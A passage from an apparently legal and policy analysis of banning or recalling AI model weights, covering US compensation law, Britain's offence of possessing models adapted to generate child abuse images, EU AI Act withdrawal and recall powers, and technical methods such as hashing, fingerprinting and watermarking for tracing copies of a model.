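An order to destroy property falls between those cases, and owners do not always win compensation. In 2018 the federal government told owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire rapidly, to destroy or surrender them. A federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation in 2021. It reasoned that the law already banned machine guns and the government had interpreted that ban to cover bump stocks, so the owners had no established right to keep them. The Supreme Court later struck down the bump stock rule for a different reason.

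Americans who downloaded K3 in July 2026 would have a stronger argument, because no federal law then barred the general public from possessing the weights. The government could reply that it may order people to destroy dangerous things without compensating them. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order healthy cedar trees cut down, without paying for their value, to stop a disease from spreading to apple orchards. The main dispute would be whether K3 is dangerous enough.

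Even an owner who won a claim for compensation might receive very little for an unmodified copy, because compensation is normally the market price and Moonshot gave the weights away. The expensive claims would come from companies that had spent heavily on fine-tuning K3 and would have to delete the result if possession were banned. A ban on distribution would avoid most of that loss by letting them keep using their fine-tuned models.

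## Britain's ban on possessing AI models made for child abuse images

Most of the American proposals on Kimi K3 would let people keep private copies. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, is stricter about one narrow kind of model. The Act criminalises possessing, making or supplying an AI model made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The government had not brought the offence into force by late August, so its wording is more instructive than its results.

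### What the offence covers

British law already banned AI-generated child abuse images. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that a 1994 amendment extended the law on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs, however they were made. A 1988 law punishes people who possess them, and a 2009 law covers some cartoon-like images. But these laws apply to images, so someone who kept a model and deleted everything it produced might have had nothing illegal for the police to find.

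The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for creating child abuse images or helping someone create them, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator". A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service. This wording avoids the dispute in the Getty case over whether a file of weights counts as an "article", and it also covers a company that offers such a model as a service.

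The maximum sentence is five years in prison for both possession and supply. In England and Wales, anyone sentenced to 12 months or more also goes on the sex offenders register. The offence also applies to British citizens and companies abroad, so keeping the file on a foreign server would not make possession lawful.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that the holder knew the file was for generating child abuse images. Defendants can instead prove that they did not know this and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who had good reason to suspect but never checked is therefore guilty, which could matter to volunteers like those who copied Civitai's models in batches. Another defence protects people who received the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Makers can use neither defence, but they are very unlikely to adapt a model for this purpose by accident.

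Internet companies commit no offence by carrying the data. Nor do hosts if they store a user's file without knowing what it is and remove it promptly once they find out. The Act doesn't define "promptly" for these models, but it gives platforms at most 48 hours to remove intimate pictures after a valid complaint. If a company commits the offence, directors who agreed to it are guilty too.

### General-purpose models and add-on files

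The ban covers only models "made or adapted" to create child abuse images, so ordinary image generators remain lawful to possess. Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, was accused of making obscene images with Stable Diffusion. In a similar case, British prosecutors could bring charges over the images but not over the model, unless someone had adapted it to create abuse images. Training on the abuse images that researchers found in the LAION collection probably doesn't make a model illegal, because a developer who unknowingly used a few of them did not make the model to produce more.

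The British offence depends on why somebody made or changed the file, regardless of what the holder plans to do with it. Someone who knowingly keeps a purpose-made model is guilty even if they never run it. A person who plans to misuse an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion does not yet possess anything illegal. Colorado's bill on printable gun files took the opposite approach and based its test on the holder's intent.

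An adapter, a small add-on file that changes what an image generator produces, is a harder case. Suppose a man keeps an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion and, in the same folder, an adapter that someone trained to make it produce child abuse images. The adapter can't make a picture on its own, but the Act covers things that "facilitate" making one, so the adapter is an image-generator. The base model's hash matches that of everyone else's copy, and the man could probably keep it if he deleted the adapter. But if he had merged the two into one file, that whole file would be an adapted model.

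A prosecutor could argue that the two files together form a single adapted "thing", especially if the man's software always loads both. Prosecutors would seldom need that argument to convict him, because the adapter is enough, but it could affect which files a court orders him to give up.

An adapter made only for adult pornography would probably be lawful, even if it could also produce illegal images. But the Act does not include the words "solely" or "mainly", so an adapter made to produce both could be illegal.

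This definition would be of little use against Kimi K3 because Moonshot built it as a general-purpose model. A similar law on hacking could ban a version of K3 that someone had fine-tuned to break into hospitals' computers, but people could still possess K3 itself.

### A milder rule for nudification tools

By contrast, section 99 of the same Act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, bans making and supplying *nudification tools*, which produce fake intimate pictures of real people, but does not ban possessing them.

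| | Child abuse image-generators | Nudification tools |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting, supplying or offering | Crime | Crime |
| Possessing | Crime | Not covered |
| Test | Someone made or adapted it for this use | A reasonable person would think someone made or supplied it for this use |
| Defence of taking all reasonable steps to prevent misuse | No | Yes |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
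| In force | Not by late August 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

Consent probably explains the difference. An adult can agree to a fake intimate picture, so a tool that makes one may have a lawful use, whereas nobody can lawfully agree to child abuse images. Parliament evidently thought it worth banning the supply of the intimate-image tool even though it was unwilling to punish people for keeping it.

### When the ban starts, and copies people already have

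Only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June 2026, as the law firm DWF explained in *Crime and Policing Act what police forces need to know now*. Another firm, Kingsley Napley (2026), wrote that the Act would take effect that day. The possession offence starts in England and Wales on a day that the Home Secretary chooses. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department choose their own dates. Prosecutors could not have used the offence before late August, and they cannot use it for anything people did before it starts.

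The offence will be narrower in Scotland, where it will cover only models for making photographs or images that look like photographs. Elsewhere it will also cover models for making some drawings and cartoons. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer quoted by Mondaq, says AI images increasingly fall somewhere between clearly artificial and photorealistic. A Scottish court might therefore have to decide how realistic a model's images are before ruling on whether possessing the model is a crime.

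Unlike the American freeze on machine guns, the British offence does not exempt models that people already have, although ministers can add transitional rules when they set the start date. The government's approach to another possession offence in the Act suggests that existing holders would have to get rid of their models. In October 2026 it became illegal to possess certain pornographic images, including realistic ones of strangulation. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* reported that the Ministry of Justice calls possession a "continuing act", so people had to get rid of images they already had, including those in cloud storage.

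By the same reasoning, someone who has an illegal model would need to delete it before the offence starts. Ordinary deletion may be enough. In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a man did not possess deleted images if he could no longer retrieve them. A court would probably treat a deleted model the same way.

### The government's reasons and the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to have them removed. According to PoliticsHome, the IWF found that people had posted 20,000 AI-generated images on one forum in a single month. That count, from 2023, includes many lawful images. IWF analysts assessed about 11,000 of the 20,000 and judged just under 3,000 to be criminal.

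Later figures count only abuse material. IWF analysts found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *New guidance for parents and carers*. They also assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to a Guardian report relayed by Al-Ahed News' *IWF Warns* (2026).

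Analysts may have found more partly because they looked harder, but that can hardly explain an increase from 13 videos to 3,440. The figures are weaker evidence for this particular offence, because they count pictures and videos without showing how many came from purpose-made models rather than from general ones that remain lawful.

Supporters of the ban also argue that people are harmed even when the child in a picture doesn't exist. One told PoliticsHome that the victims include people whose photographs are used, and abused children whom investigators miss among the AI-generated material. The National Crime Agency described a gang that took pupils' photographs from a school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images from them, and tried to blackmail the school.

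These are good reasons to ban the pictures and the supply of the models, but the case for also banning possessing them rests more on what a model can do. A person with a model can make new pictures whenever he wants and then delete them, so he never needs to keep a collection. A possession offence also encourages people to destroy their copies, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Osborne v. Ohio*.

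### Testing and research

Under the older bans on images, a developer who tested whether a new model could produce child abuse images might commit a crime if it did. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson proposed a defence for testers in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). Later that month the government told the House of Lords that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

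The defence protects government-authorised testers, such as technology companies and child safety charities. It also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that testers would be able to check models before release, though some campaigners wanted the government to do more. Testing before release is especially useful for open-weight models because developers can't repair them afterwards. But the defence permits testing without requiring it, so a careless developer could still publish an untested model.

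Ministers left the details to later regulations. They also wanted the power to make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for an authorised tester to break the safety conditions.

Independent researchers have less protection. The image-generator offence has defences for the intelligence agencies, for the media regulator Ofcom, and for anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A university researcher who kept an illegal model to study how to recognise similar ones might qualify under the last defence, but would have to prove it in court. The offence has no general defence of having a legitimate reason, although the same Act includes one for people in Scotland who possess written guidance on abusing children. Extending that defence to models would help honest researchers, but other defendants could try to use it too. Authorising more researchers in advance seems safer, provided that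 officials don't limit approval to large organisations.

### Proving the offence

A civil liberties lawyer could object that the Act makes defendants prove their innocence. A person may find it hard to show that they had no cause to suspect what one file among thousands was for. Elsewhere in the same Act, people accused of obstructing a report of child abuse need only produce enough evidence to raise a defence, which the prosecution must then disprove. The image-generator offence has no such wording, although a court might interpret it the same way to protect the right to a fair trial.

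The prosecution has to prove that the defendant possessed the file and that someone made or adapted it to create abuse images. Police can lawfully test a model as part of an investigation, but if the file has a vague name and no description, the test may not show what the model was made for, because a general-purpose model might produce illegal images too. Better evidence would include the pictures used to train it, or messages between the people who shared it.

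This requirement also addresses much of the concern that the offence is too broad, because it protects people who have an ordinary image generator and most people who have a model for adult pornography. Its protection is least certain for people who have models with more than one purpose, and for people who collect large numbers of files without checking them.

### How police could find the files

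Police would mostly find illegal models while investigating something else. For example, they may seize a computer because its owner has shared abuse images, and then find the model on its disk. The offence does not create a general power to scan private computers.

A new power lets border officers scan a traveller's device if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it contains child abuse images. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, refusing to allow the inspection is an offence. Because the power is for finding images, a traveller who carried only a model might pass the scan, unless officers had other grounds to examine the device.

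Automatic checks on websites have a similar limit. On 16 November 2026 the government announced Ofcom rules that require pornography sites to use *hash-matching*, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). Hash-matching compares content with a database of known illegal material, so it can catch a known picture when someone uploads it again but can't recognise one that a model has just made. The rules also do not extend to files on a private computer.

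The police can already prosecute people who use AI to make abuse images. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for offences that included turning photographs of real children into such images. The possession offence would add little in a case like his. It would help more against someone who has an illegal model but no images, if the police had another reason to search that person's computer.

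## Withdrawal and recall under the European AI Act

Britain bans possession of certain models through criminal law. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is "product safety legislation at heart", according to Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. It regulates companies that supply AI or use it in their work, but does not make it an offence to keep a copy of a model.

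Product-safety law has long treated goods in shops differently from goods in people's homes. If a toaster can catch fire, officials can make the manufacturer *withdraw* it, so that shops stop selling it, or *recall* it, so that customers send it back. The AI Act uses the same two terms for software, although customers can't usefully send software back.

### The Act's definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines *making available on the market* as supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A *general-purpose model* is one that can do a wide range of tasks, as Kimi K3 can. *Withdrawal* is any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available. *Recall* is any measure meant to get a system back from its *deployers*, take it out of service or disable it.

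A recall under the Act is aimed at deployers, which are people or organisations that use an AI system, except in a "personal non-professional activity". This includes a hospital or a bank but not someone who runs a model at home for fun. Recalls under the EU's general product safety law are broader because they are meant to reach consumers.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall by what a measure aims to do. A developer could therefore carry out a recall by warning its customers and telling them to delete the files, even if some copies remained.

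The definitions of withdrawal and recall also mention only AI systems, not models. According to the Act's recitals (introductory notes), a model becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The Act still lets the Commission, the EU's executive, have a model withdrawn or recalled. The Commission would presumably apply the same definitions to models, but a developer could dispute exactly what they required.

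These rules still apply to a company that gives its model away. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include putting it in a public repository and copying it onto a customer's own machines. Moonshot's upload of K3 to Hugging Face fits the first example. A volunteer who reposts K3 without a business purpose is probably not engaged in a commercial activity, so the Act's market rules would not cover the new copy.

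### The power in Article 93

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to do three things where "necessary and appropriate":

- comply with the Act's duties on matters such as documentation and copyright
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models
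- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

The third item has no condition beyond "necessary and appropriate". A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce the Act's duties. The Commission could therefore try to withdraw a model over missing paperwork, though a court would probably expect it to try a milder measure first.

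The *provider* is the person or company that developed the model, or had it developed, and put it on the market under its own name. According to its text on the Emerging Technology Observatory website, the Act covers companies based anywhere in the world that place general-purpose models on the EU market, so the Commission could address a request to Moonshot in China. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office, which supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

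Measures under Article 93 are worded as requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million (€15 million / 0.03). Collecting a fine from a company with no European office or assets would be much harder than imposing it.

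Developers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This later deadline applies to Llama 2 but not to K3, which came out in July 2026.

It is unclear whether the Commission has ordered the withdrawal or recall of any model. An evaluation and a dialogue could easily take longer than the four months between August and early December. Article 93 also does not require requests to be published, so a company might comply without the public knowing. The removals by Runway and Civitai were not ordered under the Act.

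### An order against Moonshot

Suppose the Commission finds that K3 is dangerously good at breaking into computers, and tells Moonshot to withdraw and recall it.

To withdraw K3, Moonshot could delete the model's files from Hugging Face and stop selling European customers access to it. It might not have to delete the files for everyone, because the order would concern the EU market. If Moonshot only blocked visitors with European network addresses, someone in Paris could get around the block with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

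For the recall, Moonshot could start by telling any cloud companies that have contracts to sell access to K3 to stop serving European customers, if the contracts allowed that. It has no list of the companies that downloaded K3 for free to use internally. It could post a warning for them, but it could not switch off their copies.

Article 93 is addressed only to providers, not to European sites that host their models. The Act also places duties on distributors, but it defines them as businesses that supply AI systems, which a site storing K3's weights may not do. The Commission would probably have to rely on the Digital Services Act. Under that law, a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows it is storing illegal content and fails to remove it promptly, and national authorities can order it to act against such content. A withdrawal order to Moonshot would not obviously make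 a copy of K3 illegal content. Even if it did, the host would have no general duty to search for other copies.

Derivative models make withdrawal and recall harder. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, according to Freshfields. NVIDIA's low-precision version of K3 would have taken far less. The Commission therefore probably could not treat NVIDIA as the provider of that version, and Moonshot cannot delete NVIDIA's files.

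| Copy of K3 | Effect of an order against Moonshot |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own downloads and paid service | Moonshot must stop supplying them in the EU |
| Cloud company with a Moonshot contract | Moonshot can tell it to stop, if the contract allows |
| European firm that downloaded K3 for free | Moonshot can warn it but cannot disable the copy |
| Someone else's upload on a European host | No direct effect; officials would need another law |
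| Hobbyist's copy at home | None |
| Volunteer's mirror in Singapore | None |

### Whether recall is an empty power

If recall means getting every copy back, Özcan and colleagues are right that nobody can recall open weights. A critic of Article 93 could add that the people most likely to misuse K3 are the least likely to delete it at Moonshot's request. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Özcan and colleagues note that people allegedly still used them for Chinese military purposes.

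Article 93 binds only the provider, although a recall is often said to bind hosts, cloud companies and business users too. These firms matter most for a model that few people can run at home. They would mostly act because of their contracts or other laws, or because their lawyers didn't want to have to defend the continued use of a recalled model. That could still remove a large share of K3's European use.

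Companies that build products on K3 may face separate orders. The European Commission's *Article 83* describes how national authorities can restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall a *high-risk* system if its provider fails to fix certain formal breaches, such as not registering it. A tool that uses K3 to decide who gets a loan would probably be high-risk. But a 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for such tools until December 2027, so these orders will not be much help before then.

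The power to restrict supply may be more useful than recall if the Commission uses it before the weights are public. Moonshot sold K3 as a service for eleven days before publishing the files. During a gap like that, the model is on the market but outsiders have no copies, so an order could still keep the weights private. But eleven days is very little time for an evaluation, and the Commission's authority over a Chinese company's uploads outside the EU is doubtful.

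A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also focuses on the period before release. Özcan and colleagues report that it encourages developers of open-weight models to add safeguards then, because misuse is so difficult to monitor afterwards. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An order against Moonshot would not stop a competitor from publishing a similar model.

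### Free and open-source models

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". A system is still covered if it is high-risk, falls under the Act's list of banned practices, or has *transparency* duties, such as marking AI-made images. Most chatbots and image generators have transparency duties.

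A separate exemption lets developers of general-purpose models skip some of the technical documentation if the weights are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, which is why the consultancy inno3 calls the exclusion of open AI "largely formal".

K3 probably doesn't qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. Its licence has special terms for large companies, so it may not count as free and open-source. The exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The largest Chinese models had used about twice that by October 2026, and K3 may be among them. Even if K3 did qualify, the exemption only removes paperwork. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for the withdrawal of both open and closed models.

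### Personal use

Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts people who use AI purely for personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of deployers. A student who keeps K3 on rented chips to write poems can therefore ignore a recall. So can someone who uses a recalled model at home for harmful purposes, though that use may be a crime under another law.

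The exemption depends on how the person uses the model. If the student starts using the same copy for a paid translation job, she becomes a deployer, and the recall covers her too. Probably nobody would notice, because the file and the computer would not have changed.

It also protects people only as users. Someone who reposts a model needs a different argument, usually that the upload was not commercial. This argument is plausible for a volunteer archive but much weaker for a site that sells subscriptions.

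### The ban of 2 December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban two more practices from 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other concerns systems that make child sexual abuse material. Governments and the European Parliament added both bans during negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission had not proposed either.

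*Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) supported a ban on making intimate deepfakes because existing rules, such as the Digital Services Act, mainly deal with how the images spread online. The final text applies a step earlier, to the tools used to make the images.

The prohibition covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not possessing it. Supplying a system is illegal if its intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. It is also illegal if the system predictably produces such material without significant technical modification and its supplier has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Those steps can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

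For open models, much will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification." If a user can turn off an image generator's filter by deleting one line of code, the supplier can hardly call that significant. Training a new adapter is more likely to qualify, although people can do that quickly at home. The recitals say that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer released the system, and they mention open-source releases. A developer that has lost control of its files would probably have to fix or remove the downloads it offers, but not retrieve the copies other people hold.

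The ban is also limited to AI *systems*, so it may miss an adapter that someone uploads on its own. Britain's offence avoids this problem by covering any "thing" made to create child abuse images. A European court could still decide that an adapter and the program that loads it form one system, especially since the ban refers to a system's training and architecture.

Using a system is illegal only if the deployer intends to make the forbidden material. A design studio can lawfully use a poorly protected image generator for advertisements, and it does not break the ban if it generates a forbidden image by accident. Testers who check systems for child abuse material can rely on any defence that national law provides for that work.

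The definition of a deployer excludes private users, so the ban on use may not cover a teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate at home. A court might refuse to treat abuse of another person as a purely personal activity, but prosecutors would more likely use criminal law, which the regulation leaves in place. The ban may still apply to someone who builds such a tool for himself, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, and the personal-use exemption covers only the duties of deployers.

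The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a two-person business that earns €200,000 a year from a "nudify" app risks a fine of at most €14,000 under the Act. That is a weak deterrent, though criminal penalties could be heavier.

### Systems already on the market

The regulation has no grace period for existing systems that fall under the new bans, so a company that bought a nudification tool in 2025 must stop using it for that purpose on 2 December. The regulation does give older systems extra time to comply with some other rules, such as the duty to mark AI-made content.

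The position of suppliers is less certain, because *placing on the market* means making something available for the first time. A developer that released a tool in 2024 could argue that it did this two years before the ban. The best answer is that European product law normally applies to each unit, not just the first one sold. The same regulation has a special rule letting suppliers keep selling new units of an older high-risk system, which would be unnecessary if only the first unit counted, but it has no such rule for the bans.

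If a court treats each download as a new unit, the developer must fix the tool or stop offering it from 2 December. But it is unclear what counts as a unit of a downloadable file, and the argument is easier to make about machines that leave a factory one at a time.

The ban does not require people to delete copies they already have, so a firm that keeps an old tool on a server without using it does not break the AI Act.

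## Technical means of recognising, tracing and blocking copies

To remove Kimi K3, a hosting site must first identify which of its files are copies of the model. Exact copies are easy to identify, but versions that someone has quantised or trained further are harder. Every method also needs access to the file, or at least to a service that runs the model. The methods therefore work best on public hosts, less well on rented servers, and on private machines only if somebody searches them.

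### Hashes and labels

A site can hash each upload and compare the result with a list of hashes of banned files. The check takes little computation and raises almost no false alarms, because two different files practically never share a hash.

Matching exact files would also catch many copies, because many people upload files without changing them. *ZipLLM* (2025), a study of how to save storage space, found that about 1.18 million of the 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face were exact duplicates. About a third of all repositories contained at least one duplicate file.

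Quantisation and further training both defeat this check, but a site can instead hash smaller pieces of each file. *ZipLLM* found that slightly different files often share whole blocks of weights, so if someone retrained only part of a model, the untouched blocks would still match. NVIDIA converted most but not all of K3's weights, so its version might match in places, though a version with every weight converted would not.

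Repository tags don't reliably identify copies. *TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found that only 25.8 per cent had a tag naming the family the model came from. Even among the most downloaded fifth, more than half had no such tag. Users also copy tags from other repositories, and someone who knowingly reposts a banned model has an obvious reason to leave the tag off.

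### Fingerprints

A *fingerprint* is a measurable trait of a model that survives some changes to it. Training from scratch leaves large-scale patterns in billions of weights. Fine-tuning usually shifts these patterns only a little, and quantisation mostly preserves them.

In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) fingerprint a language model using the weights that control how it relates each word to the others. They report that the fingerprint still works after quantisation, fine-tuning and *pruning*, which removes parts of a model. They also write that earlier methods often flagged unrelated models or let people falsely claim a model as their own.

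*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the way a model refuses requests as a fingerprint. The study covered 7 base models, with 2 billion to 70 billion weights, and 76 popular derivatives on Hugging Face. Quantised versions resembled their base model most closely, followed by models with adapters, fine-tuned models and then merged models, which combine the weights of several models. Quantised copies may therefore be the easiest derivatives to recognise by fingerprint, although a hash check would miss them.

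Heavy fine-tuning can make a copy harder to recognise. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several fingerprints and found that two based on weights became clearly less reliable for some fine-tuned models. The paper's own method stayed almost perfect, but researchers choose the tests for their own methods, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Small models are harder to fingerprint because they have fewer numbers to measure. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) does not guarantee that its method works for models with fewer than a billion weights. Most of the adapters that Civitai removed were probably far smaller.

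Many models that handle both pictures and text use the same language component, so fingerprints designed for text models often can't tell them apart, according to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). If a government banned the distribution of one of these models, a host that relied on such a fingerprint might also remove lawful models built on the same component.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that some fingerprints require a model's weights, while others need only its answers. A host can use either kind on the files it stores. An official who suspects a company of secretly selling access to K3 would need the second kind, because the company's customers never receive the weights.

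### Tests of descent

A fingerprint shows how similar two models are. A *descent test* checks whether that similarity is too great to be a coincidence.

Developers start training from random numbers, which leave traces in the finished weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses these traces to calculate how likely two models would be to look as similar as they do if they had separate random starts. The paper applies this test to 21 models with the same design as Llama 2, 12 of them fine-tuned from Llama 2 and nine trained independently. For all 69 related pairs, the calculated probability was extremely small.

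The test classifies a model distilled from another model's answers as independent, because the new model started from its own random weights. Even a perfect version of the test therefore could not show whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers. The test also classifies two models as related if both derive from the same model. If a banned model was a fine-tuned version of Llama, the test would flag every other version of Llama too.

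Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model derives from another using only the models' answers. They give the suspect model and its possible parent the same random openings of text and count how often both choose the same next token. They then compare the suspect in the same way with control models, which are unrelated to it. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that it derives from that parent.

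They tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, they found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of their positive results were correct. With more prompts, they found more derivatives but also more chance matches. For models with fewer than a billion weights, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56 to 77 per cent but lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 95 to 92 per cent.

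The method can wrongly link unrelated models, since two companies that separately build medical models may end up with similar answers. It can also miss a heavily retrained model, which may no longer resemble its parent. Nikolić and colleagues did not test the method against people who were trying to hide a model's origin. Their largest models had 4 billion weights, and K3 has 700 times as many.

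*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes another test, which checks a model for traces of the order in which its training documents were used. The test is costly to run, and an outsider can use it only if the developer reveals at least part of that order. Moonshot would have little reason to do this for a government that wanted to ban its model.

### Watermarks

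A *watermark* is a pattern that a developer deliberately puts into the weights, unlike a fingerprint, which is a by-product of training. Some watermarks slightly alter the numbers in the weights, while others make the model respond to certain questions in an unusual way. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of a model trained to state its name and version when asked who it is.

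Evidence is mixed on whether watermarks survive changes to a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evaluations in which watermarks meant to identify a model's output could become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports better results for the mark it proposes, which survived quantisation and, in most of the models, further training on either of two public datasets. Both findings may be right, because they concern different marks and different changes.

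A developer has to add a watermark before releasing the model. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks or any other way to trace copies in the technical reports for ten popular language models and several image and video generators. Some developers may have used such methods without saying so. But a secret watermark in K3 would help American officials only if Moonshot told them how to find it.

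### Screening 2 million models

The success rates that Nikolić and colleagues report would not apply to a hosting site. In their collection of smaller models, 383 of the 531 were derivatives, so a positive result was likely to be right. On a site like Hugging Face, almost no model would be a derivative of the banned one. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines two rates that are more useful for such a site. The *detection rate* is the share of true derivatives that a test flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of unrelated models that it flags.

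Suppose a site hosts 2 million models, 200 of which are derivatives of a banned model. A test with a 95 per cent detection rate would flag 190 of them and miss 10. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, it would also flag about 2,000 of the other models, so only about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
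| 1% | 190 | 20,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 190 | 2,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 190 | 200 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 190 | 20 | 90% |

A host that automatically removed every flagged model would delete ten models that aren't derivatives for each one that is. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for checking whether one model was derived from another, treats a false accusation as worse than a missed derivative. This priority is sensible for a host because its users can complain about a wrongful removal but won't notice a missed derivative.

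It is also hard to show that a test is accurate enough. If a test makes no mistakes on *n* unrelated models, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 0.001 per cent, they would need to run the test on about 300,000 unrelated models without a mistake. If they ran it on only 500 without a mistake, they could conclude only that the rate is below 0.6 per cent, which could still mean 12,000 wrong flags if two million unrelated models were checked.

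The test based on random starts has an advantage here because it calculates the probability of a coincidence directly. If a host flagged only models with a probability below one in a million, it would expect about two false alarms among 2 million models. But this estimate is reliable only if the calculation holds for designs very different from Llama 2.

A host could also run a second test on the models that the first one flagged. If the two tests had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, about 180 correct flags and two wrong ones would remain. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap, because both tests might wrongly match two models that were trained on similar data.

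People could check the flags instead. At half an hour each, 2,190 flags would take one reviewer about 27 working weeks. After that, only new models would need checking. Hugging Face grew from 2.75 million models in March 2026 to 2.9 million in July, or by roughly 1,200 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about one wrong flag a day.

Casper and colleagues warn that working out how all the models on Hugging Face are related would require comparing millions of pairs. Enforcing a ban on one model is simpler, because the host needs to compare each upload only with that model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* accepts that people can get around these methods with some effort, but compares their usefulness to that of fingerprints in criminal investigations. It says the main obstacle is probably getting them built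 into the platforms that distribute models.

### Marked copies for approved users

Before it publishes a model, a developer can put a different mark in each approved recipient's copy. A mark with ten binary digits has 1,024 possible values, enough to tell 1,000 recipients apart. If a copy leaks, the developer reads the mark and looks up who received it. A hash could also identify the recipient if the file is unchanged, but tracing an altered copy requires a mark that survives quantisation and fine-tuning.

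Meta could have put a different mark in each copy of LLaMA when it gave the model to approved researchers in 2023. The mark would have identified whose copy leaked, though not necessarily who leaked it, because a colleague or a hacker might have taken the file. Marking would also not have enabled Meta to retrieve the copies that spread after the leak.

Marked copies would be most useful as a deterrent. If 1,000 recipients each have a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking a model, a leak is almost certain. If fear of getting caught cuts each person's chance to 0.05 per cent, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 39 per cent. The size of the deterrent effect is a guess, because there seems to be no public case of a mark exposing a leaker.

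None of this would help with K3, because Moonshot gave everyone the same files.

### Checks by cloud providers

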